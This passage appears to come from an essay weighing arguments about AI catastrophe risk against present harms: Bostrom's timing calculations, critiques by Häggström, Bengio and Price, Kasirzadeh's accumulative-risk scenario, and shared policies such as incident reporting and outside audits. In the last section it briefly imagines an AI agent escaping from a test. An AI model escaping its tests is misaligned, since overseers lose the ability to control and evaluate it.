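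Bostrom's calculation overstates the deaths caused by short delays about threefold. For simplicity, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or 200 million people, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. If the initial risk is 20%, a one-year delay has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at his assumed death rate, but only by a little over half a point at the actual rate.

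Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first human-level systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system widely. He also considers testing the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. He warns that this works only if the people in charge follow the test results. For example, OpenAI's staff let a flagged test continue in June 2026.

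Häggström objects that people care about their grandchildren and humanity's future as well as the length of their own lives. He thinks most people would consider it mad to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent, and thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

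Consent matters even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, because some people have more reason to hurry than others. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy have time to wait. A dying woman of 80 might reasonably accept a 20% risk that her granddaughter would reasonably refuse, but a single launch would impose the same risk on both.

Häggström suspects that readers will take *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as advice, and that Bostrom can then say he was only exploring one point of view. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, but thought doing so might be one part of a more plausible view. Quoting the 97% as the risk he considers acceptable would therefore be a mistake.

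### Whether a small chance should govern policy

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, since even a slight chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics accuse people who worry about extinction of similarly arguing that if the loss is large enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice. In a related problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens some enormous harm if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can threaten a harm so large that handing over the wallet seems rational.

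In Bostrom's 2003 argument, a one-in-a-billion change in the probability of catastrophe can outweigh a year of progress. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely, so the objection is a serious problem for that argument. The objection has less force against the break-even case, because the loss there is limited to the 8 billion people now alive.

Bengio replies that this is not a Pascal's wager, because the probabilities are not tiny. He cites the survey median of 5%. His argument also does not need an infinite loss, since many outcomes short of extinction would be unacceptable too. He concedes that such surveys are not enough to determine policy by themselves, and the answers did change with the wording of the question. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds before the expected loss became small.

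Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues more generally in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already follow this rule when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to have had one, because sending home someone who did would be far worse. Price cites as a warning the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals fail, and a NASA manager responded by asking whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch.

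Price therefore thinks a reasonable case is enough for society to take a catastrophic risk seriously, but dismissing the risk requires a very strong one. He asks whether the experts who dismiss the danger have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong.

Suppose LeCun is 99% sure that his reasons for confidence are sound. Suppose also that the risk is zero if they are sound and the 10% that Hinton fears if they are not. His overall estimate of the risk should then be 1% × 10% = 0.1%, eight times the threshold of 1 in 8,000. To stay below the threshold, he would have to be almost 99.9% sure of his reasons. In 2022 he was also very sure of a forecast about language models that failed the next year.

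Price suggests too strict a safety standard for AI. He observes that about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But for 8 billion people, a risk of one in 10 million is an expected loss of 800 lives. If an AI would save a million people, refusing it to avoid that loss makes sense only if we count future generations or consider extinction far worse than the deaths it involves.

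Price's rule is more convincing as a reason to investigate a danger than as a reason to stop a technology. Research and testing are far less drastic than a ban, so a much smaller probability of catastrophe can justify them. Price accepts that a rule like his could be used to forbid almost anything, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. That does not settle the matter in AI, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all experts and they disagree.

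### Attempts to join the two concerns

Some researchers think people should not have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe, because present harms can lead to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system takes over or destroys humanity in a single abrupt event. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

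Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then AI-driven cyberattacks shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot calm them because nobody believes official announcements any more. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without any AI seeking power.

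Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence against her, because the world recovered with the help of vaccines that scientists in several countries developed together, which shows that close connections can also help societies recover. She gives a plausible account of how a society might become fragile, but she gives little reason to think that the final collapse would be permanent and does not estimate how likely it is.

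Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest and more easily defended claim that existing AI could be a risk factor for existential catastrophe. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, even if it could not cause one by itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could drive governments to build and use terrible weapons. They argue that AI could have a similar effect, for instance by feeding an arms race between America and China in which both neglect safety. They do not assess whether AI's benefits outweigh this effect.

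On this view, work against disinformation may also reduce the chance of a nuclear war, and an analyst should count that benefit. LeCun's fear that a few companies will control what everyone learns would count too, because such control is the kind of slow damage to democracy that Kasirzadeh describes. But the argument does not make every present harm existential. An employer who rejects qualified women seriously wrongs them whether or not this brings civilisation closer to collapse, and they should be entitled to a remedy without proving that it does.

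In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the future of AI at Cambridge, give a practical reason for the two groups of researchers to cooperate. They argue that policies and habits of cooperation formed now could greatly affect what happens later. People who worry about the distant future therefore have reason to care about today's rules on privacy and bias. In return, people who work on those rules can use the other group's forecasts to prepare for what is coming.

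Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend the methods companies already use to manage risk. A chemical company may face both frequent small spills and a long-term threat to its whole business, and competent managers plan for both. They place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate human extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination as high in likelihood but smaller in impact.

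People who use the grid have to say which part of the calculation they disagree about, but they can't use it to work out who is right. LeCun could put extinction in the corner for negligible risks and choose to tolerate it. Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid at all, and a shared method is little use to people who think their opponents are acting in bad faith. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that Bender does not see people who warn of extinction as natural allies, and that she and Gebru regard the choice of which risks to discuss as political.

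### Measures that serve both aims

The two groups can still support the same rule for different reasons. A duty to report serious incidents could cover both an AI agent that escapes from a test and a benefits system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families. LeCun also has a reason to support it, because his comparison with jet aircraft depends on engineers finding out what went wrong. The rule would serve both groups only if it defined incidents broadly enough to include harms like the lost benefits, not just events that could lead to mass casualties.

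Outside testing can also serve both the critics and the safety researchers. If a company has to give independent researchers access to a model, one team can check whether it discriminates against some job applicants while another checks whether it can hack a power station. Both kinds of test can rely on the same legal right of access, which is often the hardest part to win. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms, along with bans on military uses of AI, as areas where the two groups might agree.

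The groups disagree about whether to pause the training of more powerful models. A pause might give safety researchers time to solve problems that they could not solve in a race. But it would not help a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with biased software, because that software would keep running. LeCun thinks a pause would give up real benefits to avoid an imaginary danger. Its supporters therefore cannot rely on the reasons that might persuade him to accept incident reporting. They have to convince him that the risk is larger than he thinks and that a pause would reduce it.
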